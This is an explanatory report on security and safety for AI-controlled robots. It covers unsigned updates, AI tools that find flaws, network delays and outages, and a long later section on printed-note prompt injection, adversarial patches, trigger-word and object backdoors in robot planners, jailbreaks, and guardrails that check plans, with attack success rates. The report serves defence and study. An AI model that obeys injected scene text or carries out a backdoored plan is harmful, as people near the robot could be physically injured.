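Vendors need a way to send updates to robots, if only to fix flaws like these. If the robot does not check where an update comes from, an attacker can use the same route to install their own software.

The Hypershell checks its updates only with a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents of the file. If a bit gets lost during the download, the number no longer matches and the device can reject the file. But someone who changes the file on purpose can calculate a new checksum. A *digital signature* prevents this. The manufacturer creates it with a private key that it keeps secret, and the robot checks it with a matching public key, which can't be used to create a valid signature.

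The HOBOT window cleaner accepted update data from Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues without requiring a signature. Its genuine updates also travel over an unencrypted connection, so someone intercepting the traffic could replace the file. The researchers sent only harmless test data and did not install a working malicious update.

Such an update could replace any program on the robot, including the learned policy, and would remain after a restart. Makris warned that malicious software on a Unitree robot could also block later updates, including the one meant to remove it. *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), by the security company IOActive, recalls that the company's researchers infected SoftBank's humanoids NAO and Pepper in 2018 with demonstration ransomware that disabled the factory reset. A robot should therefore check signatures every time it starts and keep a clean copy of its software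 that updates cannot overwrite. It should also reject older versions, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall a genuine release with a known flaw.

A valid signature proves that an update comes from the manufacturer, but not that it works well. The manufacturer can sign a new policy that drops more cups than the old one. Signatures also rely on mathematics that may not stay secure for as long as the robot is in use. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned of recent discoveries that threaten encryption systems, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. If a robot is built to last ten years, its manufacturer therefore needs a way to replace the signature method during that time.

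### AI tools that search for flaws

A March 2026 study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found the flaws in the window cleaner, the Hypershell and the lawnmower using an AI tool called CAI. The researchers gave CAI only the name of each product. It looked for ways in and tested them, while people guided it and stepped in when a test reached a vendor's cloud. CAI helped find 38 flaws, and the researchers rated 16 as critical and 14 as high in severity.

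The work took about 7 hours, compared with an estimated 33 for human experts. The researchers acknowledge that these times are approximate and do not come from a controlled comparison. Several of them work at Alias Robotics, which develops CAI. An independent human team that examined the Hypershell got similar results in about 5 hours. Many of the flaws were easy to find, such as a default password or a missing login, so the number found reflects the robots' poor protection as well as the tool's ability.

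Even so, AI makes this work easier for people without specialist training. Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how his vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. AI tools can also find subtler errors than a missing password. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Anthropic reported in December 2026 that its Claude models found 11 of 21 known historical bugs in ordinary software without hints.

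Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recommend that manufacturers use the same tools before release. Unlike outsiders, manufacturers have the original source code and can repair the flaws they find. But some are not interested. Hypershell told the researchers that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". When IOActive reported robot flaws to six vendors in 2017, four answered, and two promised fixes that they never delivered.

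### How many known flaws have a fix

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the results of the first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

| Records | Finding | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,134 assessed | Attack possible over a network or from nearby | 897 | 79.1% |
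| 255 specific to robots | Attack possible over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
| 255 specific to robots | Confirmed fix | 127 | 49.8% |
| 255 specific to robots | Possible serious effect on physical safety | 81 | 31.8% |

Only 8 of the 1,134 records required someone to touch the hardware. For AI software, 90% of the flaws had a confirmed fix, a much higher share than for robots.

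These are shares of published flaws, so they do not mean that a third of all robots could injure someone. Modern Robotics & A.I. does not explain how the group chose which disclosed flaws to assess. Any such collection also depends on which machines researchers examine. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that they concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. Expensive hospital robots could have just as many flaws that nobody has looked for. The collection may also be missing some published flaws. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, for example, chose not to request numbers for their 38 findings in CVE, the public system for cataloguing software flaws.

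The reported share of fixes may be too low, because a company can repair its cloud without telling anyone. Even when a fix is available, some owners may not install it on their robots. The figure for physical safety is the group's own judgement, and the group stresses that it does not represent proven attacks. VicOne, a security company that helped build the database, has a commercial interest in robot security, although it describes the community as vendor-neutral.

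### From access to injury

Researchers have watched through the cameras of other people's robots, sent movement commands without logging in and used one humanoid to attack another. No account of these flaws reports that a real attacker injured anyone. IOActive mentions a woman's death at an Alabama plant, but that was an accident in which an industrial robot restarted. Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals had used the Shark flaw.

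The lack of documented injuries is only partly reassuring. If a hacked robot hit someone, investigators might blame a malfunction unless they checked the network records. Connected robots strong enough to do serious harm are also still rare in homes.

Serious harm is physically plausible. Laflamme warns that an intruder could switch off the G1's collision detection, and the robot weighs about 41 kilograms. If all of that mass moves towards someone's chest, the contact formula from the previous section gives:

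μ = (41 × 40) ÷ (41 + 40) = 20.2 kg, so v_max = 280 ÷ √(20.2 × 25,000) = 0.39 m/s

That is about a quarter of normal human walking speed, although limits for robot arms are only a rough guide for a walking humanoid.

An independent safety function can prevent some of this harm. For example, a separate controller could measure the speed of the home robot's arm and cut power to the arm when it moves faster than 0.5 metres per second. An intruder with root access to the main computer could then move the arm, but not fast enough to exceed the force limit for a brief blow to the chest.

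This works only if the main computer cannot change the controller's settings or replace its software. If the phone app can raise the speed limit, an intruder who controls the app can raise it too. An intruder may also be able to block the stop signal. In Ding and colleagues' test cell, the program that received the stop command ran on the G1's ordinary computer, where an intruder with root access could make it ignore the command. On the Vision 60, an attacker who cuts off the operator may also cut off the remote stop, but a button wired directly to the motor power would still work.

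An intruder could still cause a serious injury below the speed limit if the robot is holding a knife. The limit also does not stop an intruder from watching the family through the camera.

An intruder could also trigger the emergency stop of a walking humanoid to make it fall on someone. According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, an attacker could switch off the HOBOT's suction while it is attached to a window. If the window is above a street, the robot could fall on a passer-by. A safety function that cuts all power would also make it fall, so a separate circuit would have to keep the suction running whatever the main computer commands. Keeping a distance from people cannot protect someone wearing the Hypershell, and a sudden loss of support on a staircase could make the wearer fall. Its motor controllers would need their own limits on force and how quickly it can change, which app commands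 could not override.

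## What happens when the network is slow, absent or wrong

A robot can become dangerous even without an intruder if its information arrives late, stops arriving or is false. Delay is the time between an event and the moment the robot can act on the message about it. This delay varies, which is called *jitter*, so a message that usually takes 20 milliseconds may occasionally take 300. Networks also lose some messages, and the robot then has to rely on older ones.

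### Why old data makes a robot overshoot

Suppose a robot's hand is 10 centimetres from a cup. Ten times a second, a controller moves the hand by half the distance in the latest measurement. If that measurement is d steps old, the distance x changes like this:

x(n+1) = x(n) − 0.5 × x(n−d)

The table gives the distance to the cup in centimetres, and a minus sign means that the hand has gone past it.

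| Time | Fresh data | Data 0.2 s old | Data 0.3 s old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 s | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 s | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 s | 1.3 | −5 | −5 |
| 0.5 s | 0.3 | −7.5 | −12.5 |
| 1.2 s | 0.0 | 1.9 | 15 |

When the data is old, the hand reaches the cup after 0.2 seconds, but the controller still has measurements from when the hand was 10 centimetres away, so it keeps pushing. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the hand swings back and forth and gradually settles. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, each swing is larger than the last, until the arm reaches its speed or joint limits.

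Smaller corrections prevent this but slow the robot. If the controller corrects only a tenth of the distance each time, the hand never passes the cup, even with data 0.3 seconds old. The hand then takes 1.4 seconds to get within a centimetre of the cup, compared with 0.4 seconds with fresh data and the larger corrections.

Delay also increases the distance a robot must keep from people. The earlier KUKA calculation used speeds of 1.6 metres per second for the person and 1.0 for the robot. At those speeds, detecting the person 0.2 seconds late adds 0.52 metres, which raises the required distance from 1.17 metres to 1.69. Designers have to use the longest delay the system allows, because a single message can arrive later than the average and make a distance based on that average too short.

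### Why learned policies are slow

A VLA has billions of parameters, and the computer has to read them from memory each time it runs the model. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 VLAs on a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer built for robots. Without optional optimisations, one run took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds.

The slowest model, VLA-0, has 3.75 billion parameters of two bytes each, or 7.5 gigabytes. The Jetson reads 273 gigabytes per second, so one pass through the model takes at least 27 milliseconds. VLA-0 writes its movements as 208 pieces of text and needs a pass for each, which adds up to 5.7 seconds, close to the measured time. GR00T N1.7 is almost as large but was 53 times faster, because it refines a whole chunk of movements in a few passes. Model size explained at most 15% of the variation in speed.

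Only 10 of the 19 configurations that Xu and colleagues tested produced movements as fast as the simulated robot used them, at 20 per second, or one every 50 milliseconds. This is a lenient test of safety, because a model that takes two seconds to produce 50 movements would pass, at 40 milliseconds per movement. The robot would still start each batch of movements based on a picture that was already two seconds old.

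Running the model elsewhere can be faster or slower. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) lists delays for π0 based on an earlier analysis, *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026). The last column applies the walking and robot speeds used above.

| Where π0 runs | Estimated delay | Distance closed in that time |
|---|---|---|
| On the robot's own Jetson Thor | 53 ms | 0.14 m |
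| On a powerful nearby server, over Wi-Fi 7 | 8 ms | 0.02 m |
| On the same kind of server, over 4G | 73 ms | 0.19 m |
| In a slow cloud, over 4G | 273 ms | 0.71 m |

These are calculations of what the hardware could achieve, and real systems are slower. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, cite 13 milliseconds for π0's network delay alone, over a wired connection in perfect conditions.

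### Moving while the model computes

A robot can finish its current chunk of actions, then stop and wait for the next one. It can also keep moving while the model computes the next chunk, but the old and new chunks may not fit together. For example, the old chunk might take the arm over an obstacle and the new one under it. Switching between them jerks the arm, and averaging them could steer it straight at the obstacle.

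Black and colleagues at Physical Intelligence developed *real-time chunking* to avoid this. Their robot carries out a movement every 20 milliseconds, so with a delay of about 120 milliseconds, it carries out six more movements from the old chunk before the new one is ready. The method fixes those six in advance and computes the rest of the new chunk to continue smoothly from them.

The researchers tested this on a two-armed robot running π0.5, a successor to π0. In 480 trials, the robot attempted six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and folding shirts. The researchers added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay to some trials. With real-time chunking, the robot completed the tasks just as quickly despite the extra delay. When it stopped and waited instead, it became steadily slower as the delay grew. Averaging the chunks made the arms shake so hard that they triggered the robot's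 protective stop.

A robot that moves smoothly can still react slowly. At the longest delay, about 16 movements are already fixed when the camera takes a new picture, so for 0.32 seconds the policy cannot respond to a hand that has just appeared. In that time, the person and robot from the earlier example get 0.83 metres closer.

*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation the method needs by simulating delays of up to 200 milliseconds during training. This cut the average delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds without making the robot worse at building boxes or making espresso.

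Longer delays are much harder to handle. Agouzoul compared four remedies in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, using SmolVLA, a small VLA. At a delay of 20 steps, which is one second in LIBERO, success without any remedy fell from about 61% to 10–12%. With the original version of real-time chunking, it fell from about 75% to 20%. With A2C2, the best remedy, it fell only from about 70% to 58%. A2C2 adds a small model that uses the newest image at every step to correct the next movement.

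The system in *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also relies on fresh pictures. A large model in the cloud supplies information about the task, and a small program on the robot combines this with the current camera image. Peng, Ma and colleagues compared the system on a real arm with VLASH, a method that predicts where the arm will be when the new movements start. With an extra second of network delay, success on a task with a static scene fell from 100% to 80% for their system and from 100% to zero for VLASH. In a changing scene, their system fell from 90% to 70%, and VLASH again fell to zero. There were only ten trials per condition, but the difference between the systems is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

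Jitter may interrupt a robot's work less than a long typical delay does. In simulations of robots that share a cloud server, *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving* (2026) found that jitter hardly affected how often robots ran out of movements, while a higher median delay made this more common. A chunk of movements keeps the robot working when a message is occasionally late, but it doesn't protect someone who steps in front of the robot during the delay.

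### Outages in which stopping was dangerous

The best-documented cases of connected robots stopping in large numbers involve driverless taxis. On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 Apollo Go taxis, run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, 2026), the cars had lost contact with the cloud, so they followed their "minimal risk" procedure, which was to stop where they were. Baidu had still not published the exact cause when FintecDaily reported that the service had partly restarted in the summer (*用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启*, 2026).

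Some of the cars were on busy ring roads, and other vehicles ran into the back of several of them. One passenger was stuck for almost two hours with lorries passing on both sides, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, and the car's emergency call system did not help him. The doors did open, but a traffic officer cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) said some people hesitated to get out because of the traffic. Police reported no injuries, but the stop was clearly a hazard, because a car stopped in a fast lane, unlike one stopped in a car park, can cause a crash.

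A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 switched off traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, and that a backlog of these requests delayed some of them and added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also affected mobile networks.

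Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025), in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, report that stalled Waymo cars blocked junctions and, according to at least one city official, got in the way of emergency vehicles. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended the service earlier. Waymo paused the service during the power cut and later began sending its cars more information about regional outages.

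A robot can also lose its cloud service permanently. Moxie, a companion robot for children aged 5 to 10, depended on a language model in the cloud for conversation. When its maker, Embodied, ran out of money, it warned owners in its *Closing FAQs* that the robots would probably stop working within days. The company later released OpenMoxie, software that owners could run at home to replace the cloud. According to Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*, robots without it would stop working once the servers closed. Moxie is only 38 centimetres tall, so it was unlikely to injure anyone when it stopped working. A larger robot that could still move after its vendor closed would be more worrying, because there might be nobody left to fix its security flaws.

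### Remote operators

Remote staff can help a robot with a situation its software cannot handle, if there are enough of them. Suppose a company has 300 robots and ten operators, who each need a minute per request. If every robot asks for help once an hour, five requests arrive per minute and the operators can answer ten. If a power cut makes every robot ask once every ten minutes, 30 requests arrive per minute, and the queue initially grows by 20 a minute. Hiring enough operators for an ordinary day therefore does not prepare a company for a fault that affects every robot at once.

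Each operator also sees events late. If the video takes 0.1 seconds to arrive, the operator 0.25 seconds to react and the command 0.1 seconds to return, the robot responds 0.45 seconds after the event. At the speeds used above, this delay adds 1.17 metres to the required distance and doubles the KUKA arm's total. An operator who steers directly can also overshoot, like the controller in the first table, and may compensate by moving slowly or pausing after each movement.

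Owners of a home robot such as NEO can book a company employee to supervise it. It is safer if the employee chooses the task or the route and the robot avoids people by itself, because the robot can still stop for a child if the connection fails halfway through a movement.

### Wrong data from other devices

A message can arrive on time and still be false. A motion sensor may report an empty room because the person in it is asleep. If a door sensor's battery runs out, its last message may still be "closed" long after someone has opened the door, and last week's map may not show a new cot.

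The safest rule is to let outside data make the robot more careful but never less careful:

permitted speed = the lower of (limit from the robot's own sensors, limit from outside data)

The robot slows down when the motion sensor reports a person behind a door, before its camera can see anyone, but it still checks with its own sensors when the motion sensor reports an empty room. Suppose the motion sensor misses 5% of people and the robot's own sensors miss 1%. A robot that slows down when either detects someone would miss only 0.05% of people if the two fail independently, compared with 5% if it relied on the motion sensor alone. The failures may not be independent, since a person asleep under a blanket is hard for both to detect.

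A drawback of this rule is that a motion sensor stuck on "occupied" slows the robot all day. The robot can reduce the problem by comparing sensor reports with what it sees. If its laser scanner measures an open doorway while the door sensor reports "closed", the robot should ignore the door sensor and tell the owner to check it. Near places it cannot see, such as the far side of a door, the robot has to move slowly enough to stop for somebody who suddenly appears.

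*Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (2026) describes a simulated robot that uses a map of signal strength to send its cloud requests from places with good reception. Its requests failed less often, but moving people, obstacles and other network traffic can make such a map out of date.

### Designing for a lost connection

The most important protection is to keep on the robot itself everything that prevents injury, including the sensors that detect people and the program that stops the motors. If the cloud fails, the robot then loses some abilities but can still stop. The whole VLA does not have to run on board, because a much simpler program can measure distance and limit speed.

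Data sent over the network needs a time stamp showing when it was measured, so that the robot can work out its age and reject anything too old. *RAVEL* (2026) also uses the age of each observation, to keep a VLA's movements aligned with the moment the robot carries them out. Time stamps work only if the sensor's and robot's clocks agree. If the sensor's clock is 0.3 seconds fast, a message that is 0.3 seconds old looks new.

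A *watchdog timer* handles missing messages by restarting a countdown whenever a valid message arrives and stopping the robot if the countdown reaches zero. Suppose a detector sends ten messages per second and the network loses 1% of them at random. A watchdog that reacts to a single missing message would stop the robot about every ten seconds. One that waits for three in a row would stop it about once a day, but the robot would react 0.2 seconds later and need another 0.52 metres of distance. Real losses often come in bursts, for example when somebody stands between the robot and the router, so engineers have to measure them in the actual building.

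A watchdog alone doesn't check whether a message is correct. If the camera program freezes and keeps sending the same picture, each message restarts the countdown. The program therefore has to timestamp each picture with the moment the camera took it, not the moment the program sent it, so that the robot can reject repeats.

Designers also have to decide what the robot does when the countdown ends. In *Pipette* (2026), a simulator for laboratory robots, an arm that repeatedly fails to reach its policy server holds its position with the gripper open. That is harmless in a simulation, but a real arm carrying a cup would drop it. A walking humanoid has to keep its balance, and a driverless taxi on a ring road needs to leave the traffic lane. According to 凤凰网, the final draft of a mandatory Chinese standard would require driverless cars to rely on their own systems when communication or remote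 help fails.

A home robot could do something similar by switching to reduced operation. It would refuse new tasks that need the cloud, slow down, put any cup it is carrying on the nearest table and return to its charger if the way is clear. Developers have to test this behaviour as carefully as normal operation, for instance by unplugging the router while the robot is on the stairs or is handing somebody a hot drink.

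## Attacks through what the robot sees, hears and was trained on

An outsider can also misdirect a robot without breaking into its software or disturbing its network. If a language model or a VLA controls the robot, a printed note on the table may be enough, because the note reaches the model through the same inputs as the owner's request.

Ordinary software keeps commands separate from data, so a photo viewer can display a picture of a written command without carrying it out. A language model has no such separation between the developers' instructions, the owner's request and whatever the camera and microphone have picked up, and it uses all of them to decide what to do next. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) studies a simulated household system in which the modules that plan, act and check the result all read the same text, which contains both the task and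 the robots' observations. If the example robot reads a note on the fridge, nothing in that text marks the note as less authoritative than what the owner says.

Attackers can use three mechanisms. In a *prompt injection*, the model reads a text correctly but wrongly treats it as an instruction. An altered image or object contains a pattern that pushes the model towards a wrong movement, although a person sees no instruction in it. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that somebody put into the model by tampering with its training before the robot went on sale, and a chosen word or object triggers it.

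### Notes, signs and speech

*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that requires only a printed note in view of the camera. The researchers put plastic fruit and vegetables on a table next to three coloured baskets, with the note below the baskets. A model received a photograph of the table and a command, such as to put a fruit in the blue basket, and had to choose an object and a basket. The researchers tried 20 misleading notes and one harmless greeting on three models, with three layouts and three commands, and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials.

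An attack succeeded if the model chose what the writer of the note wanted. The success rate is roughly the product of two shares:

success rate ≈ share of trials in which the model mentions the note × share of those in which it obeys

| Model | Mentions the note | Obeys when it mentions it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
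| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

Neither the harmless greeting nor notes that looked like ordinary labels ever diverted any of the models. Notes that claimed official authority worked on GPT-4o and Gemini in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on the command. Notes that rewrote the sorting rule always failed when the command named only a basket, but succeeded in 20% of trials with GPT-4o and 38% with Gemini when the command spelled out the rule. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating the rule gave the note something to overwrite.

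The evidence is somewhat weaker than the number of trials suggests. The ten repetitions used the same photograph and a setting that makes a model's answers nearly identical, so each model faced only 180 different attacks. The trials also did not involve moving a robot arm.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, placed another vehicle in the path of a real robotic vehicle, so the correct decision was to stop. They printed signs designed to make a model drive on and photographed them with the vehicle's camera in different light and from different positions. GPT-4o chose to drive on in 88% of cases with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with the sign beside it, compared with 4% without a sign. InternVL did so in 54%, 42% and 17% of cases, respectively. GPT-4o's explanations mentioned the risk of a collision but then cited the sign as evidence that driving on was safe.

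This attacker never touches the vehicle, but Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the instructions the developers gave the model and can test signs on the model beforehand. A sign's wording mattered more than its colours and other aspects of its appearance.

A demonstration with a robot dog attracted more attention but is much weaker evidence. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* (June 2026) reports that the security company VicOne had trained the dog to trace a heart when it saw a picture of a smiling woman and to take a fighting pose when it saw a boxer. At a conference in Taiwan, researchers placed a flyer with words about fighting in front of the woman's picture, and the dog punched the air. The model was VicOne's own, and the article doesn't say how many trials were run. It also doesn't mention a test with a harmless flyer, which would show whether the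 words mattered or whether covering part of the picture was enough.

Speech can have the same effect as a note. If a television is on while the owner asks for a cup, the robot's speech program may turn both voices into text. Samarakoon and colleagues cite earlier work in which instructions hidden in audio got past defences that checked only text.

In the default version of the system that Nagaraja and colleagues tested, the language model chose the next action for every robot in a team in response to a single request. Text that only one robot had observed could therefore also change what its teammates did.

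### Patterns that mislead the model

Chance changes in light or camera angle can make a policy fail, but an attacker can search for the change that does the most harm. An attacker with access to a model's parameters can calculate how each pixel affects the output and adjust a picture until the model outputs the movement they want.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a single natural-looking patch that steers a VLA towards a movement the attacker has chosen whenever the patch is in the camera's view. The attacker cannot change the model, its training data or the owner's instruction, but needs either access to the model's internal calculations or a way to submit pictures and instructions and see the resulting movements. A burglar who has only seen the robot through a window has neither, unless its manufacturer uses a model that anyone can download. VicOne's chief executive told iThome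 that many robot makers use open models.

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) shows how much access to a model's parameters matters. The researchers added faint noise to pictures for an image-editing program controlled by the model Qwen2.5-VL. When they calculated the noise using that model's parameters, the model produced the attacker's plan in up to 94% of cases. The same pictures worked on InternVL in at most 14% of cases and on GPT-4o in about 1%. Saving the pictures in the compressed JPEG format reduced the 94% to under 4%. These figures are only a rough guide to physical attacks, because the noise covered the whole picture and a sticker would change only part of what a robot's camera sees.

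But manufacturers should not rely on keeping their model secret. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) develops a patch designed to work on VLAs whose internals the attacker cannot see, including in real-world settings.

### Backdoors from training

In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University (2025) hid a backdoor in robot planners, language models that turn a request into a list of steps. They assumed that the robot uses a large model on a central server together with a small set of extra parameters tuned for a particular job, such as kitchen work. They did not change the large model but tampered with the tuning, usually by altering a tenth of the tuning examples.

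They tested seven models. The planners produced the harmful plan in 97% to 100% of cases when the request contained a chosen trigger word. Without the trigger, the planners behaved normally in more than 99% of cases and completed simulated household tasks about as often as planners without a backdoor. A developer who tested only everyday requests would therefore have found nothing wrong.

The team also ran a compromised planner on a real robot arm with a toy knife. The arm made a cutting motion on a model hand instead of a plastic apple. The test shows that an arm can carry out such a plan, but not how reliably it would do so.

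The attacker has to supply the training data or control the tuning, and someone later has to include the trigger in a request. A supplier could arrange this more easily than a stranger. *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026) quotes the Binghamton researcher Adnan Siraj Rakin, who points out that many robot companies do not train their own language models and may use one from a third party.

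With a VLA, the trigger can be an object, so nobody has to say anything. *BadVLA* (2025) used objects such as a mug or a stick as triggers in simulated tasks. The stick set off the hidden behaviour in up to 98.3% of cases, and without it the robot still succeeded at 93.3% of the tasks in one test set. *AttackVLA* (2025) combined an object with a phrase to make both simulated and physical robots carry out a long sequence of movements chosen in advance.

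An attacker may need to alter very little of the training data. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports a backdoor that was made by altering 1% of the data and tested on a real robot. In a collection of 10,000 demonstrations, 1% is 100 demonstrations, which a single contributor could provide.

### Separating instructions from observed text

The simplest defence against prompt injection is to tell the model to ignore any instructions it sees in the scene. Samarakoon and colleagues compared this with two other defences. One asks the same model, in a separate request, whether the plan follows the original command. The other uses software to cover all text in the picture before the model receives it.

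| Successful attacks | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Told to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| All text covered | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the defences made the models worse at sorting fruit when the note was harmless, but sorting fruit requires no reading. A robot that cannot see text also cannot distinguish two medicine bottles by their labels or read a warning that the floor is wet.

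Chang and colleagues therefore tested helpful signs as well as misleading ones. In image editing with GPT-4o, a filter that removed every embedded instruction stopped the program from following any of the misleading ones, but also any of the helpful ones. In one comparison, a GPT-5 program without any defence ignored all the misleading texts, so it would have looked very secure in a test made up only of attacks, but it followed only 3.7% of the helpful texts.

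Their own defence splits the work into three requests to the model. The first lists all the text and symbols in the picture, the second judges whether they are a genuine warning or an attempt to change the task, and the third makes the plan. With this defence, misleading texts succeeded in about 2.5% of cases on average across image editing and simulated household tasks, and most models followed more than 95% of the helpful texts. In a demonstration with a real robot arm, the defended version warned the user about a note saying that the paint on a toy was still wet, while the undefended one moved the toy. Making three requests instead of one slows the robot down.

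Nagaraja and colleagues tried using a separate request for each robot in a team. This made attacks less successful but did not stop them completely, because each robot's own observations still arrived together with its task.

A home robot could also ignore instructions from anyone outside the household. Burbano and colleagues consider this workable in closed settings but not on public streets, where a self-driving car may have to obey a stranger holding a sign at roadworks.

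### Checking the plan before it runs

Another program can check a plan before the robot carries it out, whether a note, a backdoor or an ordinary mistake produced it. RoboGuard, from Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, starts from general written rules and a map of the robot's surroundings. A language model that never receives the user's request turns them into specific conditions. For example, a rule against blocking emergency exits might become "do not stop in area 4". Every condition must hold:

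safe plan = condition 1 AND condition 2 AND ... AND condition n

A conventional program then checks the proposed plan step by step and, if the plan breaks a condition, replaces it with one that does not. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always meets the conditions. The proof does not cover the language model that wrote the conditions, so if the model omits a condition to keep an exit clear, RoboGuard will allow the robot to block that exit.

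RoboGuard's developers tested it in simulation and on a wheeled robot. It reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3% to under 2.5%, with no loss of performance on safe plans. An independent study found a much smaller reduction. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six such checks in simulated homes. With GPT-4o as the planner, the robot caused the intended harm in 47.7% of attacks without a check and in 23.9% with RoboGuard. RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of attacks, so at least 6 percentage points of this 24-point drop must have another cause, such as variation between runs.

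EMBGuard, a trained classifier, had the best result in that comparison, 19.6%, when it read only the text of the plan. Adding the camera picture worsened its result to 31.2%. The two studies tested RoboGuard on different tasks and attacks, so neither of its figures is wrong, but the gap between them is a good reason to distrust results that come only from a defence's developers.

The Binghamton team's own check, PROTEA, looks for harm that is spread over several steps. For example, a robot may put someone's medicine in a cardboard box and later throw the box away, though each step looks harmless alone. PROTEA removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, then has a language model judge one action at a time while keeping a record of where everything is. Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *PROTEA*, tested it on household plans to which they had added harmful behaviour.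 None of these plans came from the backdoored planners, so the results do not directly show how well PROTEA would stop their colleagues' attack. DeGeurin (2026), in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, reports that the university presented both papers at IROS 2026, a robotics conference.

PROTEA helped the weaker judges. Phi-4, for example, caught only 51% of the harmful plans when it read each plan in one go, and considerably more with PROTEA. But PROTEA made stronger judges overcautious. With Grok-3-mini, the share of alarms that were false rose from 7% to 31%, while the share of harmful plans it caught stayed at about 95%. It flagged discarding clean towels, which is wasteful but harmless. Stronger judges did better when they read the whole plan in one go.

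False alarms would make up a much larger share of all alarms in a real home, where nearly every plan is harmless. If a check wrongly stopped 2% of harmless plans, a robot doing 20 tasks a day would refuse a harmless one about every two and a half days. The owner might then switch the check off, as with Brandt's oversensitive robot arm. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) offers a compromise called SafeGate, which can approve a command, reject it or ask a person for missing information.

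These checks only work if the robot produces a plan. A VLA that turns pictures directly into movements may never produce one, so a check has to examine the incoming instruction or the movements instead.

### Testing whether a robot refuses

Anyone who can give the robot commands, including its owner, may also ask for something dangerous. Developers train language models to refuse such requests, and a *jailbreak* is wording designed to get round that training. Wang and colleagues used five kinds of jailbreak to disguise requests for 300 dangerous household tasks in ten categories, including fire, electric shock and poisoning. Without a separate check, the robot completed the harmful task in 32% to 55% of cases, depending on the jailbreak.

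A refusal test should record what the robot does as well as what it says. One of the jailbreaks gets the model to output the steps of a task even while refusing it in words, so a tester who read only the reply would count that as a pass. Some dangerous plans fail because the robot is clumsy, and a more capable robot with the same model might carry them out.

The test also needs harmless requests, because a robot that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues included 300 of them and found that no single check did best on all three measures: preventing harm, allowing harmless tasks and speed. Checks that used only fixed rules added almost no time, while those that used a language model were the slowest. Refusal tests are unlikely to uncover a backdoor, because the testers do not know the trigger.

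### Limits outside the model

The independent speed limiter that restrains an intruder also works against notes and backdoors, because it doesn't depend on judging whether a text is trustworthy. It slows harmless tasks without blocking them. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) also describes simple rules that check each action just before the robot carries it out. These rules cover fewer dangers than a check of the whole plan, but they are fast and easy to understand.

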